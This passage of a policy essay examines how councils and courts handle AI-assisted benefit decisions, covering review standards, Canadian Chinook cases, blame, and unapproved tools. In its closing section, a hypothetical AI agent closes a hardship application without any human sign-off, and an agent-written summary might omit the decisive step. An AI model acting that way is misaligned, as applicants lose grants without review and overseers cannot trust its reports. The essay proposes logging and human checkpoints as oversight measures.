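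Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is adequate for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because information about a system's reliability may become central to a rational decision once officials depend on the system. He also cites *Balajigari*, a 2019 ruling that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that the authority has the relevant information. That helps hardship applicants, because their grants depend on what an officer considers a pressing need.

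The choice between Craig and Huq matters most for a council that has made only limited inquiries. Suppose it read the supplier's accuracy figures and tried the tool on 20 old files. Under the ordinary standard, a court would probably accept that. It might not if the tool summarised asylum interviews and the court looked more closely. A council that made no inquiries would be vulnerable to challenge under either standard. The English law firm Browne Jacobson warns in *AI in local decision making* that councils may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain the source, relevance or quality of key inputs.

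Few hardship applicants will test any of this in court. The applicant would have to learn that the council used AI, find a lawyer and bring a claim within three months. If she won, the court would usually send the decision back for the council to make again.

### "Process over substance"

Canadian courts have heard challenges to decisions that officials made with the help of software, and they have tended to treat the software as irrelevant. The best-known ruling is the Federal Court of Canada's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). A visa officer had refused a work permit to Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to start a business installing lifts and escalators. Haghshenas argued that the decision rested on AI because the immigration department uses a tool called Chinook to process applications.

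Justice Henry Brown accepted that AI had assembled the input but found that an officer had made the decision. In his view, the court should ask whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI, and to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

Chinook is probably not AI. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the department describes it as a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays information from its case system. HR Insider also quotes the department as saying that Chinook doesn't use AI. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat a language model that writes a new summary of someone's file. Brown's reasoning would still apply to such a model, because it doesn't depend on the type of software.

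His approach has merit where the reasons are specific. According to the officer's notes, Haghshenas forecast profits of more than $540,000 in his first year without evidence of any clients, and he hadn't budgeted for a workshop or warehouse. A judge can check those objections against the business plan, whether a person or software drafted the notes. The same method could help the boiler applicant. The bank's letter is on page nine of her file and the refusal doesn't address it, so she might be able to show that the decision was unreasonable without proving anything about AI.

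It works less well when the reasons look adequate and the complaint is that the officer never read the evidence. Brown relied partly on the principle that courts presume an officer has reviewed everything in the file unless someone shows otherwise. An applicant could hardly show otherwise without a record of what the officer opened.

Later applicants have raised Chinook too, including those in *Raja* (2023), described in CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, and *Kumar* (2024). In *Mehrara* (2024), about refused study permit and visa applications, the court considered how much people are entitled to know about the technology. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* sums up the court's answer as "not much at all". If courts review only the reasons and presume that the officer read the file, they need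 to let applicants see the evidence that could rebut the presumption.

### Who takes the blame

The council is legally responsible for its decision, but people in the office and the local newspaper are more likely to blame the officer who signed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish applies the term to a human operator who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had limited control over it, which protects the system's reputation.

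One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Much of the blame went to the operators. The hardship officer is in a similar position if her screen shows "savings of £1,400" and she acts sensibly on it.

The argument against dividing responsibility is that it makes everyone less careful. A judge who could blame a mistake on a bad summary would have less reason to read the papers, which is presumably why the English guidance makes judges personally responsible for whatever they issue. The research on accountability and automation bias described earlier gives this argument some support.

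This reply is convincing for a judge who has the time and the documents, but much weaker for an officer with eleven minutes a file, because fear of blame doesn't give her more time. Fear of blame could even make things worse, since an officer who expects punishment for every bad letter has a reason to stay quiet when she discovers that the tool has been leaving things out. The council then loses its easiest source of information about the tool.

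Holding the council responsible for the caseload also needn't reduce the officer's own responsibility. If she had time to open the file, had been clearly instructed to do so, and signed without looking, she should answer for that. If the council gave her eleven minutes and a tool it had never tested, her manager should answer first, even if a more suspicious officer might have caught the error.

The supplier often escapes both kinds of blame. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. That won't always be the council using a system, because it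 can control its officers' workload but can't retrain the model.

### Errors too spread out to notice

Even a careful officer sees too few cases to detect some of the tool's faults. Suppose one applicant in ten needs a translation, and the tool omits a decisive fact from 5% of files with a translated application form and from 2% of the rest.

| | Translated files | Decisive fact missing | Other files | Decisive fact missing |
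|---|---|---|---|---|
| One officer, one week | 20 | 1 | 180 | About 4 |
| 100 officers, one week | 2,000 | 100 | 18,000 | 360 |

Even if the officer caught every omission, most would concern people who didn't need a translation, so she would have no reason to suspect a problem with translated forms. An ombudsman who investigates one complaint is in the same position. Someone who pooled the figures from all 100 officers would see the difference immediately, but if the officers work for 50 different councils, perhaps only the supplier or central government could pool them.

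Human sign-off makes the pattern harder to recognise, because the records show decisions by 100 people, any of whom might have been careless. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* considers whether claimants can use the *Tameside* duty and equality law to challenge public bodies that fail to collect this kind of information. The South Wales Police ruling is encouraging for claimants because it didn't depend on proof of bias. A council could avoid such a challenge by recording which applications involved a translation and comparing the error rates every few months.

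### Tools the employer doesn't know about

Every log and comparison described so far depends on the organisation knowing which tool its staff used. If someone used a free chatbot on a personal phone, the signed decision looks the same as any other.

In November 2026, Handlogten, a retired American public safety lieutenant, looked for rules on AI use in policing, where an officer's report can become evidence against someone. *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?* (Handlogten, 2026) reports none above the level of the individual agency. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice information, updated in June, mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage about detecting malware. The state police forces in Washington and Illinois had internal rules. Washington's force bars unauthorised AI from its devices, and Illinois's force bars staff from putting criminal justice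 or personal information into any public AI system.

The Washington rule, as Handlogten describes it, applies only to the force's own devices, so it doesn't cover personal phones. The Illinois rule applies to the data instead of the device, so it does cover them, but the force has little chance of detecting a breach. Washington's AI task force has recommended that officers attest that they reviewed AI-assisted reports for accuracy, but this recommendation concerns official tools. An organisation could also have staff state on each decision whether they used any AI, approved or not. Some would lie, but hiding AI use would then require a false statement on the record, which most officials would hesitate to make.

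### When the tool acts on what it finds

An AI agent can use other software and carry out a task in several steps, with little or no instruction between them. The hardship office might use one to check new applications for missing documents. The agent finds that a bank statement is missing, emails the applicant, waits seven days and closes the application when she doesn't reply. She hadn't seen the email. The council has in effect refused her, but there was no letter for the officer to sign.

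An information-tool policy doesn't fit AI agents well, because it assumes that a person decides after the information is gathered and before anything happens. An agent can affect the applicant while it is still gathering information. Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* also mentions a warning from the EU's data protection supervisor that errors may cascade through multiple decisions before anyone spots them.

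The ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents on 8 October 2026. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30 requests under six themes, from data security to lawful processing, with the most (eight) on transparency. Under automated decision-making, the ICO asked how logging can support lawful decisions that have several stages, which is the difficulty in the missing bank statement example. The ICO will use the answers to inform its guidance and the planned statutory code.

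The ICO has already settled that a council is responsible for what its AI agent does and can't blame the agent. "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance," said the ICO's Richard Nevinson, quoted in Stan (2026), *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. But this doesn't help the council find out what the agent did, and the ICO acknowledges that policy alone can't solve many of these problems.

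Of the records it asked about, a tamper-evident log of each action and which agent took it is much more valuable than a summary produced after the task. If the agent writes the summary, it can leave out the step that mattered, just as a summary of a file can. If separate software keeps the log, an officer or an ombudsman could see that an email was sent on Monday and an application closed the following Monday, and work out what had happened to the applicant.

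The council could also stop the agent from closing any application. The agent could still search, send reminders and prepare the file, but if an applicant didn't reply, the application would go to the officer, as failed checks went to staff in Norfolk. She might phone the applicant before deciding whether to close it. The extra work depends on how many people don't reply. If ten of 200 applicants a week don't reply and each case takes five minutes, the officer needs an extra 50 minutes a week.
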